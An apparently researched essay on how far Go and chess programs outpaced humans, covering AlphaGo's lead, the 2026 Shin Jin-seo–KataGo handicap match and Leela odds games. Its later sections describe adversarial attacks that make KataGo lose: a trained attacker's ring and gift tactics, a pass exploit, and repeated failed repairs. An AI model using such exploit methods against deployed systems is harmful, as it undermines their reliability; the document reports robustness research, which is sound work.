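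Adjusting for staff and hardware makes sense for judging how much better DeepMind's methods were. It helps less in predicting when a program will beat the champion, because a forecaster has to guess when someone will decide to spend the money. Brundage quotes a report that, about a year earlier, game-AI experts had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. They were right, but DeepMind kept its result secret for three months, so even people who expected such an effort could not see how far it had got.

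### How much computing power explains

If equipment accounts for much of AlphaGo's lead, the same relationship should appear in the longer history of Go programs. Thompson and colleagues collected ratings and computing power for programs in both games and fitted a line of this form:

rating = a + b · log₁₀(computing power)

The constant a sets the level of the line, and b is the number of rating points associated with a tenfold increase in computing power. They measured computing power in positions examined per second for chess and in arithmetic operations per second for Go. The Go measurements start in 1990 because they found very little data on earlier hardware.

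| | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Programs used to fit the line | 31 | 104 |
| Rating points per tenfold increase in computing power | 242 | 246 |
| Share of the variation in ratings explained | 88% | 49% |
| Typical distance of a program from the line | 180 points | 396 points |
| Growth in computing power per year | 38% | 95% |
| Average rating gain per year | 37.6 points | 84 points |

The two slopes are almost identical, although the games needed different kinds of search for most of their history. The Deep Blue team used a similar figure, 200 points for each tenfold increase, when planning how much hardware they needed to beat Kasparov.

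Go programs gained rating points about twice as fast as chess programs, and their computing power grew about twice as fast on a logarithmic scale. At 246 points per tenfold increase in computing power, growth of 95 percent a year should add about 71 points a year, which is most of the observed 84. The paper is inconsistent about the total growth since 1990, giving a hundred billion-fold in one place and 390 million-fold in another. Doubling every year for 28 or 29 years gives roughly the smaller figure.

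The line fits individual Go programs much less well than chess programs. Computing power explains only about half of the variation in their ratings, and a typical program is about 400 points away from the line, close to the gain from two tenfold increases in computing power. The other half of the variation comes partly from the move to Monte Carlo tree search in 2006, the use of neural networks, and errors in converting handicap games to ratings.

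Master used a tenth of the computing power of the version that beat Lee. According to the line, this should have lowered its rating by 246 points, but its rating was 1,119 points higher. That puts Master 1,365 points above the line, a gap larger than AlphaGo's original lead over Crazy Stone. Games between related programs probably exaggerate the gap, but hardware used during play cannot be the cause.

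### AlphaGo and Deep Blue

Thompson and colleagues also estimated that AlphaGo used roughly 7,500 times as much computing power against Lee as Deep Blue used against Kasparov. They counted AlphaGo's chips, assumed 16 processors per chip, and got about 36,000 processors, 75 times Deep Blue's 480. They then multiplied by 100 because chips had become about a hundred times better in the two decades between the matches.

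This estimate is very rough, with errors in both directions. It counts too many chips, because it adds the 280 GPUs of the largest 2015 version to the 48 TPUs of the version that played Lee. But it also treats each TPU as 16 processors, while Thompson and colleagues point out that a single TPU contains about 65,000 units for multiplying numbers. The true ratio could easily be ten times larger.

At 246 points per tenfold increase, 7,500 times the computing power (3.88 tenfold increases) should be worth about 950 points, or about 1,200 if the ratio was really 75,000. A Go program might gain that much by moving from a machine like Deep Blue to one like AlphaGo's, but other Go programs already ran on much newer machines than Deep Blue, so these figures do not measure AlphaGo's lead over them.

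Subtracting 950 points from the rating of the version that beat Lee leaves about 2,790, still some 860 points above Crazy Stone. The fitted line therefore implies that AlphaGo's methods would have produced a much stronger program than any of its rivals even on a machine of Deep Blue's power. This estimate extrapolates the line a long way, and neural networks might have been too slow to be useful on such a machine. But the calculation does not support the idea that AlphaGo beat Lee simply because computers had become 7,500 times faster.

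### Why the correlation cannot settle the cause

Computing power and ratings both rose for decades, and two rising series will be correlated even if neither affects the other. A better test compares changes. If computing power drives ratings, a program with much more of it than its predecessor should have a larger gain in rating.

Thompson and colleagues ran this test in an appendix. In Go, a tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 209 points, close to the original 246, and changes in computing power explained 24 percent of the variation in gains. In chess, the gain fell from 242 points to 93, and changes in computing power explained only 3 percent of the variation. The test is harsh, because programmers may need years to make good use of a new machine, but the 88 percent for chess depends on the shared upward trend.

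Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim mainly on experiments that run the same system with different amounts of computing power. In Grace's collection of such tests for Go, programs gained about 100 points per doubling in the middle of the range, or some 330 per tenfold increase, and AlphaGo gained about 190 per tenfold increase at the top. More computing power clearly makes a Go program stronger, and the fitted slope is about the right size.

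Hardware's contribution is much harder to separate from software's when both improved together. A well-funded project can hire more researchers and also buy more machines, so a correlation across programs will attribute to hardware some of the improvement that came from the researchers. Thompson and colleagues found that the cost of the hardware used for Go peaked twice, first when MoGo's programmers turned to supercomputers in 2008 and again when AlphaGo played Lee. In chess, it peaked with Deep Blue and then fell.

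Software also determines how much a program can gain from a faster computer, as was already clear from Monte Carlo tree search. AlphaGo's networks then gave programmers a reason to use hundreds of GPUs. When a new method makes extra hardware worth buying, there is no single way to divide the improvement between the two.

### Whether Elo hides exponential progress

The ratings of chess programs rose in a straight line, even though computers had become exponentially faster and algorithms had also improved. From this, Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten argued that exponential growth in the inputs to AI can produce much slower growth in performance. Thompson and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about chess and Go.

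Some readers objected that the Elo scale is itself logarithmic, and Felten answered them in a post for Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. He agreed that one can replace each rating with its exponential and get a scale, which he called ExpElo, that makes exactly the same predictions. With the usual Elo formula, the conversion is:

ExpElo = 10^(Elo/400)

On the ExpElo scale, a player with twice an opponent's rating should score twice as many points as that opponent. A steady gain of 37.6 Elo points a year becomes growth of about 24 percent a year. A tenfold increase in computing power, worth 242 Elo points in chess, multiplies ExpElo by about four. The returns to computing power still diminish, but much less sharply than a straight line on the Elo scale suggests.

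Felten preferred Elo because it fits the way people already classify chess players. The US federation divides them into classes 200 points wide, a system it adopted long before anyone argued about AI. This is a reasonable argument about convenience, but it doesn't show that going from 2600 to 2800 is the same increase in ability as going from 1000 to 1200, which can't be calculated from game results alone.

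The choice of scale doesn't affect whether AlphaGo was ahead of the trend. If the scale changes, the trend line changes with it, and AlphaGo is still ahead by the same number of years. Felten's argument is about how impressive a given amount of progress is.

Felten also pointed out that both scales have a ceiling, because no one can play better than perfectly. A chess player who makes no mistakes in half of her games would draw those games against a perfect opponent and, at worst, lose the rest. She would score at least 25 percent, which puts her at most about 200 points below perfect play. Felten cited research by Ken Regan that put perfect chess at around 3600, when the best engines were rated about 3400 to 3500. Stockfish has since reached 3707 on one list, so either the estimate was too low or that list's ratings are too high.

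The limit set by perfect play may help explain why DeepMind's method gained so much more in Go than in chess. AlphaZero was only 50 to 100 Elo points ahead of Stockfish, which may already have been close to perfect. Go programs in 2015 were still well below the best humans, who were themselves far from perfect, so a better method could gain much more.

### How large the jump was

Measuring AlphaGo's lead in handicap stones avoids mixing rating scales. AlphaGo on one machine was 961 points stronger than Crazy Stone in even games. When it gave Crazy Stone four stones, it still scored 77 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 210 points. The handicap therefore reduced its lead by about 750 points, or roughly 215 per stone if four handicap stones count as 3½. At that rate, the full version's lead of 1,215 points equals between 5½ and 6 stones. Go programs had gained about one stone a year over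 three decades, so by this measure AlphaGo was nearly six years ahead rather than fourteen.

Games against people suggest a smaller lead. Fan Hui was a professional 2 dan, which is equivalent to amateur 6⅔ dan. AlphaGo beat him 8–2 overall, which corresponds to a lead of about 240 Elo points, or slightly more than one stone, and puts AlphaGo at nearly 8 dan. Lee judged that he could give it a stone or two, which would put it at 7 or 8 dan. The best older programs were at 5½ to 6 dan, so AlphaGo was about two stones ahead of them.

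Master's lead over the trend was larger. Its 60 straight wins imply that it was at least 500 points, or a little over two stones, stronger than its average opponent. If those opponents were about 9 dan, Master was 11 dan or higher. Programs improving by one stone a year from 5½ dan in March 2015 would have reached only about 7 dan by January 2017.

| Comparison | AlphaGo's lead | Years of earlier progress |
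|---|---|---|
| October 2015 version and Crazy Stone, at 84 rating points a year | 1,215 points | 14 |
| The same two programs, with points converted to stones | 5½ to 6 stones | Nearly 6 |
| October 2015 version and older programs, from games against people | About 2 stones | About 2 |
| Version with one GPU and Crazy Stone | About 270 points, or 1¼ stones | Slightly over 1 |
| Master and the trend from March 2015, from games against people | About 4 stones | About 4 |

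The two-year figure is the best estimate for the program that caused the argument in January 2016. It uses human opponents on both sides of the comparison, although ten games against Fan Hui and Lee's opinion are limited evidence. The fourteen-year figure is the only one that supports Yudkowsky's figure of a decade, and it depends on dividing DeepMind's points by a rate from a different scale.

Measured by games against people, Master's lead over the Go trend was about as large as the biggest jump AI Impacts found in chess, in 2008. The lead may have been several times larger, because its 60 wins set only a lower limit and ratings from games between programs put Master nearly 3,000 points above Crazy Stone.

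Other programs soon left the old trend too. In March 2015, Chikun Cho, a professional 9 dan, gave Crazy Stone a three-stone handicap and won. In 2016, according to Thompson and colleagues, he beat DeepZen, a new version of Zen, by only 2–1 in even games.

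## How far ahead of the best humans are programs now?

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat the program KataGo 2–1, but he began every game with two handicap stones. In chess, the engine Leela Chess Zero wins most fast games against grandmasters even when it starts without a knight or a rook. These head starts measure a program's lead better than ratings do, because they come from games against people. The head start a person needs also depends on how much time they have to think, especially in chess.

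### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

The Korea Baduk Association organised the match in Seoul for the tenth anniversary of Lee Sedol's games against AlphaGo. Shin, who is 26 and the best player in the world, chose the handicap himself. Son reports in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo* that Shin thought people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" but that three stones would make him the favourite.

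Shin had five hours for each game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, according to the Chinese newspaper report *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026). DoNews' *申真谞受让两子击败KataGo，人机大战扳平比分* reports that KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020, but this detail is uncertain because DoNews generated the item automatically.

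The Korea Times put the value of the two stones at 18.5 points, and other reports give 17 or 18. Before the first move, the program used for the broadcast gave Shin a 99 percent chance of winning. That estimate is based on both sides playing about as well as the program does, so it is a poor guide to a human player's chances.

| Game | Date | Result | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 July | Shin resigned | 245 |
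| 2 | 19 July | Shin won by 4.5 points | 290 |
| 3 | 21 July | Shin won by 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. In the first game KataGo's second move was an unusual approach to one of his corners. Shin thought the move might have lost KataGo about a point, but it made a month of his preparation useless. On move 103 he tried to split KataGo's stones into two groups and lost his lead in the fight that followed. KataGo then captured five stones in the lower right corner. KataGo led by an estimated 28.8 points when he resigned, a swing of about 47 points from the start.

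For the second game, Shin chose an opening that left less room for surprises. International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* describes a known sequence of 53 moves that settled about a quarter of the board within five minutes. Shin had planned to avoid fighting, but because he had time to spare, he cut White's large central group in two on move 102. Korea JoongAng Daily credits that move with securing his advantage. KataGo still recovered 14 of the 18.5 points. In the third game it recovered only seven, and Shin's estimated chance of winning never fell below 95 percent.

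Some headlines left out the handicap, including one in 羊城晚报 and International Business Times Australia's *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*. Readers could easily conclude that a person had overtaken the best Go program. Shin said his result did not compare with Lee's single win over AlphaGo, which came in an even game.

Shin also doubted that he could beat KataGo consistently with two stones, and before the match he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice with that handicap. Three games are too few to show whether he could, since a player who wins only one game in four would still win at least two out of three about one time in six. Earlier results at two stones are also mixed. Ke Jie lost to Tencent's program Fine Art in January 2018. Lee Sedol won one game and lost one against the Korean program HanDol in December 2019, but his head start was smaller than Shin's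 because he still had to give White komi.

Before the match, some analysts suggested that even the best players might need six stones, according to The Korea Times. That now looks far too high. If a two-stone handicap is worth 18.5 points and counts as 1½ stones, a six-stone handicap would be worth nearly 70 points, and KataGo recovered far less than that even in the game it won. Taken at face value, the match puts KataGo about a stone and a half above Shin when he has hours to think. His doubts and his practice results suggest the true figure is somewhat higher, perhaps two stones.

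KataGo may also have been playing below its potential for this kind of game. Shin said that "AI's weakness seems to be that it is too perfect", because it does not take desperate risks when it is behind. A program gains nothing by setting traps if it calculates as though its opponent will answer every threat correctly. Chess programmers have found that a program can give much larger handicaps once they train it to play from behind.

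### How KataGo learned at a fiftieth of the cost

KataGo, a free program David Wu released in 2019, learns from self-play like AlphaGo Zero but needs far less computing. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) compares it with ELF OpenGo, Facebook's copy of AlphaZero, which took about 74 GPU-years to train (the work of 74 graphics processors running for a year). KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo after training for 19 days on about 27 similar processors, or 1.4 GPU-years.

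Several changes contributed to the saving, including one to how thoroughly KataGo searched each move in self-play. A network needs a great many games to learn who is winning, because each game provides only one result, and quick searches produce games faster. But the network learns to choose better moves only from searches thorough enough to improve on its first guess. KataGo therefore searched a random quarter of the moves thoroughly, with 600 simulations each at the start of training, and the others with 100. Only the thoroughly searched moves became training examples. The average was 225 simulations per move, so the same computing power could produce more than two and a half times as many games as it would if every move were searched thoroughly.

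Another change gave the network more to learn from each game. AlphaGo Zero's network learned only who had won, while KataGo's also learns to predict who will own each point of the board at the end and by how many points the winner will lead. Suppose Black loses because the network rated a dead group in one corner as safe. The result shows only that the evaluation was wrong, but the record of ownership shows where. Wu found that these extra predictions still helped when the program was about as strong as a professional.

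They also let KataGo estimate the score, not just the chance of winning. That made it possible to value Shin's two stones at 18.5 points and to track his lead from move to move.

KataGo's training is efficient, and its users have since trained it for much longer. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts the training of KataGo's later networks at over 15,000 GPU-days, compared with 513 for the original. The later networks are stronger, but no one can measure them against AlphaGo because DeepMind never released it.

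Games against people don't show that the programs' lead has grown much since 2017. Master's 60 straight wins implied that it was at least two stones stronger than its average opponent. Nine years later, Shin won two of three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. The time limits were very different, and Shin is better than Master's average opponent was. But professionals may also have become stronger in the meantime.

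### How professionals improved after AlphaGo

Go ratings compare professionals only with each other, so they can't show whether the whole group has improved. Judging their moves with a much stronger program avoids this problem.

In a 2023 paper in PNAS, Minkyu Shin, Jin Kim and two colleagues assessed 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. For each one, they used the program KataGo to compare the chance of winning after the professional's move with the chance after KataGo's own choice. The smaller the difference, the better the move. The comparison required 58 billion simulated positions, or ten thousand per move.

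The quality of professional moves had changed little for decades, but it rose clearly after AlphaGo. Moves that made a game differ from every earlier game in the records studied also became more common. These new moves were more strongly associated with good play than before, so professionals had not simply become more careful with the moves they already knew.

Programs are the likely cause, given the timing and the fact that professionals began to train with them in those years. It is less clear how much of the change came from understanding rather than memorisation. A move that is new to human records can still be copied from a program's recommendation while preparing at home. The measure also favours players who imitate programs similar to KataGo. But since KataGo is much stronger than any professional, players who agree with it more often have almost certainly improved.

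Shin's second game shows that memorised moves can help against a program. He knew the 53-move opening from its wide use since AlphaGo, and it settled a quarter of the board before KataGo could create complications there.

Park Jung-sang, a professional 9 dan who commented on the match, told The Korea Times that without the past decade of learning "even a three-stone handicap would have been difficult". If he is right, the best players have gained about one stone since 2016, which equals three professional grades. That is a lot for players who were already at the top, and the PNAS study can't confirm it because it does not measure improvement in stones. Even a half-stone gain would mean that a program that can give the best players two stones in 2026 is stronger than one that could have done so in 2016.

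### What chess ratings leave open

Chess engines have kept improving since they passed the best players in about 2005. In 2020 Stockfish's programmers brought part of AlphaZero's approach into the strongest classical engine by adding a small neural network to judge positions, while keeping the alpha-beta search. Stockfish's rating is now far above any human's. Stockfish 17.1 had 3792 points in May on the blitz list of CCRL (2026), a volunteer engine-testing group. Hindustan Times' *Total Chess 2026* (2026) gives Magnus Carlsen, still first in the world, a rating of 2805.6.

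Those two numbers come from separate scales, and ratings differ even between engine lists. Stockfish 18 has 4103 points on another list from CCRL, for a form of chess that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. The extra 311 points don't measure how much stronger it is than the older Stockfish 17.1. Part of the difference is probably due to the shuffled positions producing fewer draws.

The rating lists show that engines are still getting better at beating other engines. Measuring how far ahead of humans they are requires games in which the human starts with an advantage.

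### A knight, a rook or a queen

Chess players call a head start "odds", and the stronger side usually gives it by removing one of its own pieces. In 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the best players in the world, each with a different handicap. He drew when it started without a pawn. Four years later the grandmaster David Smerdon beat Komodo 5–1 when it started without a knight, so a knight was clearly too large a handicap for that engine.

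Leela Chess Zero, a free engine modelled on AlphaZero, has since played over a million odds games on Lichess. The table lists some of the most informative results. Each time limit shows the minutes for the whole game and the seconds added after each move.

| Date | Opponent | Leela gives | Opponent's time | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 3–7 |
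| December 2024 | Awonder Liang | Knight | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | 9½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 min + 30 s | 3½–4½ |
| January 2025 | Fabiano Caruana | Knight | 3 min + 2 s | 8½–½ |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Mid-2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | 3 min + 2 s | 9½–4½ |
| November 2025 | 17 players, up to international master | Rook | 90 min + 30 s | 22–9 |
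| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | Queen for a knight | 3 min + 1 s | 14–20 |

Navara and Liang had almost the same rating, but Leela lost heavily to one and beat the other easily nine months later. For the first match, its programmers used a normal network with a setting called contempt, which makes the program treat its opponent as weaker. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) describes the network they then trained specially for games that start with a piece missing. Most of the improvement against people therefore came from playing better from behind, and is weak evidence of Leela's strength in even games.

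A program that is behind in material should avoid exchanging pieces. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who helps run the odds project, explains why in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, the forum thread that opens with Kaufman (2025). A side behind 9 to 8 has better chances than one behind 5 to 4, although both are missing one unit. The specialised program keeps pieces on the board and the position complicated until its human opponent overlooks something.

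Blitz leaves people little time to deal with those complications. Nakamura lost his rook match even though he also had the first move in eight of the fourteen games. He drew a match of one-minute games in which Leela started without its queen. In the March 2026 challenge, Leela played without its queen and its opponents played without one knight. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that grandmasters and other masters played more than 400 games at the slower time limit. Only Xiong, whose blitz rating was over 2700, won more games than he lost, and he had a losing record after his first day.

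With more time, strong players do much better. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) announced the first knight-odds match against a grandmaster with an hour or more per player. Benjamin, who had advised the Deep Blue team in 1997, was by then rated 2473. He won two games, lost one and drew five. In Blass's *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025), Kaufman said that Leela had spent only one to one and a half seconds on a typical move.

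The games in Jerusalem in November 2025 provide the best estimate of how much time matters. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares the two conditions directly:

- With 90 minutes and 30 seconds per move, Leela scored 71 percent at rook odds against players with an average rating of 2166. That is the result of a player rated 2321.
- In blitz, it scored 75 percent at the same odds against grandmasters from the world's top 50, whose average rating was 2714. That is the result of a player rated 2909.

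The difference of almost 600 points is larger than the gap between an ordinary international master and Carlsen. It comes mostly from the human players' performance, because Leela played at blitz speed in both cases. Nobody in Jerusalem won a rook-odds game with an accuracy below 97 percent, as measured by Lichess, and some players lost with over 90 percent.

The project estimates from these results that, in a slow game, a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds and a player rated about 2600 at knight odds. It values a rook at roughly four pawns in the starting position and a knight at three, so one pawn is worth about 200 rating points. If that pattern continues, a player rated 2800 would need a head start of about two pawns to break even, and only a player rated about 3200 would break even without odds.

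The two-pawn estimate is a long extrapolation from a few dozen games, many of them against teenagers who were probably better than their ratings. It is also probably too low for the best engines, because a pawn is worth more between stronger players and because Leela was running up to twelve games at once on a single graphics card. But it agrees with Blass, who wrote in October 2025 that the best players would still beat Leela in slow games at knight odds. The lead over the best players therefore seems to be worth less than a knight in slow chess, while in blitz it is worth more than a rook.

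The Go match is comparable to the slow chess games because Shin had five hours. Nobody has trained a Go program for handicap games against people as thoroughly as Leela has been trained for odds games. The improvement from 3–7 to 9½–4½ in chess suggests that such training could improve KataGo's result against Shin without making it any stronger in even games.

### When people stopped improving engines

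An engine can be much stronger than any person and still benefit from a person's advice. Kasparov tested such partnerships in León, Spain, in June 1998, when he and Veselin Topalov drew 3–3 in a match in which both could consult a computer. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers, so the machines may have cancelled out much of his advantage, although six games is a very small sample.

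From 2005, a series of online "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of people and engines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won the first one with ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Hydra, which beat Michael Adams in the same month, also entered but did not reach the final. The amateurs used several engines, compared their suggestions and chose which lines to search for longer. Both were far too weak to correct an engine with their own chess knowledge, so their skill lay in managing the programs.

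People could therefore still help engines play better in 2005, when the best engines were about level with the best players or already ahead. It is much harder to say when that stopped being true. In a 2014 freestyle tournament, teams that included people won 53 games and engines playing alone won 42, by the writer Kevin Kelly's count. This is weak evidence that people still helped, because the totals depend on how many entrants of each kind took part. An engine playing alone reportedly won a similar tournament in 2017.

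A person improves an engine's play only by overruling its mistakes more often than its good moves. As engines make fewer mistakes, chances to help become rare. Any remaining benefit is also hard to detect because more games end in draws. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly all games in recent world championship finals have been drawn. Human help probably stopped making a visible difference sometime between the late 2000s and 2017, but the draws would hide a small contribution even now.

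## Can people still beat a superhuman Go program?

Shin Jin-seo needed two handicap stones to win his match against KataGo, but Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, has beaten a version of the same program in 14 of 15 even games. His method, which another program discovered, makes KataGo lose a large group of stones that almost any club player would save. KataGo's developer and outside researchers have partly repaired the weakness.

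### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first posted in 2022, describes how Pelrine and his colleagues trained the attacking program. They froze the strongest KataGo network of the time so it could not learn from its losses. They could run it on any position but did not use its weights. The attacker started from a much smaller network with random weights and played about a million games.

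The attacker's training resembled self-play, with two changes. The attacker learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. When its search reached a position where KataGo was to move, it took the reply from KataGo's network instead of its own network.

An attacker that starts as a random network would lose every game against a strong opponent and learn very little, so the researchers first trained it against early, weak versions of KataGo. They moved to a later version whenever the attacker won more than half its games. They then increased KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 playouts per move. Training the attacker took 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

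The finished attacker used only 600 playouts per move. It won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search and 973 of 1,000 when KataGo used 4,096 playouts. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 41 of 50 games against a million playouts per move and 36 of 50 against ten million, which would take a good home computer over an hour per move. Even with a billion playouts, KataGo chose a losing move in each of five positions where it had gone wrong with a million.

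### Whether KataGo was superhuman in these games

The researchers had no games between this network and top professionals, so they estimated its strength through other programs. They started from ELF OpenGo, which had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 players with 80,000 playouts per move. They assumed that it would beat the best living player, then rated 3845, at least 90 percent of the time. Games between programs then linked ELF OpenGo to KataGo:

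| KataGo's playouts per move | Estimated rating | Comparable human level |
|---|---|---|
| No search | About 2740 | Weak professional |
| 8 | About 3060 | Top 500 in the world |
| 512 | About 4500 | Over 600 points above the best player |

KataGo's play is estimated to become superhuman at about 128 playouts. Ratings from games between programs tend to exaggerate differences in strength against people, but most of the exaggeration cancels out here because the calculation goes down about 1,660 points from ELF OpenGo to KataGo without search, then up about 1,760 points to KataGo with 512 playouts. Dividing all the gaps between programs by 1.82, the factor from the Computer Chess Index, still leaves KataGo more than 500 points above the best player.

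At 4,096 playouts, KataGo was almost certainly superhuman in ordinary games. The 1,000 wins against KataGo without search are much less surprising, because many professionals could also beat that version.

### The ring that KataGo cannot judge

The attacker places a few stones that look doomed, and KataGo surrounds them. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, which the attacker slowly encloses from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the stones inside it or breaking out, but it treats the ring as safe and plays elsewhere until it is too late.

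*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* analyses one game in which KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent before move 10. The attacker set up the inner group at move 20 and began the encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could still have saved the ring with moves that, according to the paper, someone who had played for a few months might find. In most games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 99 percent until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before.

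David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested that the error comes from how the network counts a group's empty points. It passes information from stone to stone, and in a ring the information can travel all the way round, so the network may count the same points several times. The researchers found some support for the idea that the shape itself causes the error. In a position from a real game, changing the colour of one stone broke the ring without changing who was winning or which move was best, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions very differently.

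### An attacker that loses to beginners

The attacking program plays Go very badly. One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points in two games included in *Human games*, the project's collection of game records. The public also played it on the KGS server for a month, and after more than 2,300 games it ranked about 17 kyu.

The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat novices, and novices beat the attacker. Ratings place all players on a single line, so they can't represent this cycle. The attacker won 973 of 1,000 games against KataGo, which by the Elo formula would put it about 620 points above KataGo and more than 1,200 points above the best living player.

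The attacker's results against earlier versions of KataGo also did not vary consistently with their strength. At one stage of training, it was winning more often against the strongest network without search and less often against a very early one. The researchers' explanation is that the early network, like a human beginner, made many unnecessary defensive moves when ahead, and some happened to save the group under attack.

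### The earlier attack, which depended on scoring

The researchers' first attacker won in a different way, and its wins are much less convincing. It took one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo passed, apparently because it evaluated the game as won. The attacker then passed too, which ended the game, and won on the count.

KataGo lost because of the Tromp-Taylor rules, a scoring system for computer Go that counts stones still on the board as alive. So KataGo got no points for the territory around its opponent's scattered stones. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move, it predicted a win by an average of 134 points, but it lost by an average of 86.

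Critics objected that KataGo had played sensibly by human standards. Human opponents agree at the end which stones are dead and remove them before counting, so a person might well have passed in the same position. The researchers replied that KataGo had trained with the rules used in these games, and that they had set it to use those rules and turned off its optional features for playing like a human. KataGo therefore made a real mistake under the rules in force, but the critics were still right that these games are almost no evidence of its skill at Go. The attack also worked only when KataGo used little or no search, and failed completely by 32 playouts.

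After the researchers added a simple ban on early passing to KataGo, this attacker lost every game. They trained a new attacker against KataGo with the ban, and it learned the ring. The ring wins by capturing stones, so the objection about scoring does not apply, and it works whether or not KataGo has the ban.

### Games won by hand

Pelrine was the Go expert among the researchers. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a post on an online forum, puts him at about amateur 6 dan, and Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur rank. He learned the method by studying the attacker's games. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program, then the strongest on KGS. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* reports that he had no computer help while playing.

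Pelrine also beat the same program after giving it three, five and nine handicap stones. A professional with nine stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. In separate games, he beat KataGo and Leela Zero, another free program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, when each used 100,000 playouts per move.

Vice says even intermediate players could exploit the weakness, while *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* tells readers they probably can't do it themselves. The post is closer to the truth. A human player can easily see that the ring is in danger, but must also enclose it against a very strong opponent and keep enough of the board for the capture to decide the game.

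Other programs have the same weakness. The attacking program, which had trained only against KataGo, won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. An ordinary 17-kyu player would expect to win none. People who adapted the method by hand did better, and beat both programs as well as Tencent's Fine Art and Sai.

### Three attempts at a repair

In December 2022, Wu began having about 0.08 percent of KataGo's self-play games start from positions with rings of stones. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against KataGo with 1,600 playouts. But after further training against the repaired networks, the attacker won 47 percent of its games even when KataGo used 4,096 playouts.

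Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this repair and two others. They trained new attackers against each, with these results:

| Defended program | Attack | Attacker's wins at 512 playouts | At 4,096 | At 65,536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | – | 75% | 56% |
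| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the last attacker in the series | – | 59% | 42% |
| The same | Ring, from two separately trained attackers | 81% and 91% | 4% and 5% | – |
| Program with a vision transformer | Ring | – | – | 78% |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo needlessly offers two stones, a move that would make sense only if it could capture one stone back. Go forbids a move that recreates an earlier whole-board position, and the attacker arranges the stones so that this rule blocks the recapture. One of the attacker's dead groups then comes back to life. The blunder is hard to explain because KataGo's network receives the moves that the rule forbids as part of its input.

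In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May the gift attacker's win rate had fallen from 91 percent to zero, and the ring attacker's from 65 percent to 3 percent. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older ring attacker for another 293 GPU-days, less than 1 percent of the compute used to train KataGo. It won most of its games again by using a larger ring, because KataGo had learned to handle only the kinds of rings it had seen in training.

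For the second defence, the researchers alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each round, KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest attacker, and the final version beat all the earlier attackers. It still lost to a ninth attacker it had not met in training. The two separately trained attackers failed against deeper search, so this defence made new attacks harder to find. But it seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play. The 2022 network it started from won 66 percent of its games against the final version at 4,096 playouts, a lead of about 115 rating points.

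The third defence used a different kind of network. KataGo and the other programs use convolutional networks, and Wu had suspected that their reliance on neighbouring points caused the problem. A vision transformer can combine information from distant parts of the board directly. Tseng and colleagues trained one from scratch and estimated that it reached top human level with 32,768 playouts, though it had played professionals only three times, winning two. It also lost to rings. Tseng and colleagues now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only itself may never need to learn to judge shapes it rarely creates.

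These results cover networks only up to May 2024, and KataGo began releasing larger ones that month. Shin's match in 2026 did not test the weakness, because he played to protect his lead. A current KataGo probably resists the 2024 attacks, since each repair worked against the attacks it was built for. Whether it would resist a newly trained attacker is an open question, but past results give little reason to expect that it would.

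Tseng and colleagues say people can also still carry out some of the newer attacks by hand. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, has a game from March 2024 in which Pelrine beat KataGo's December 2023 network. KataGo played without search, so this is much weaker evidence than his earlier wins.

### One date or two

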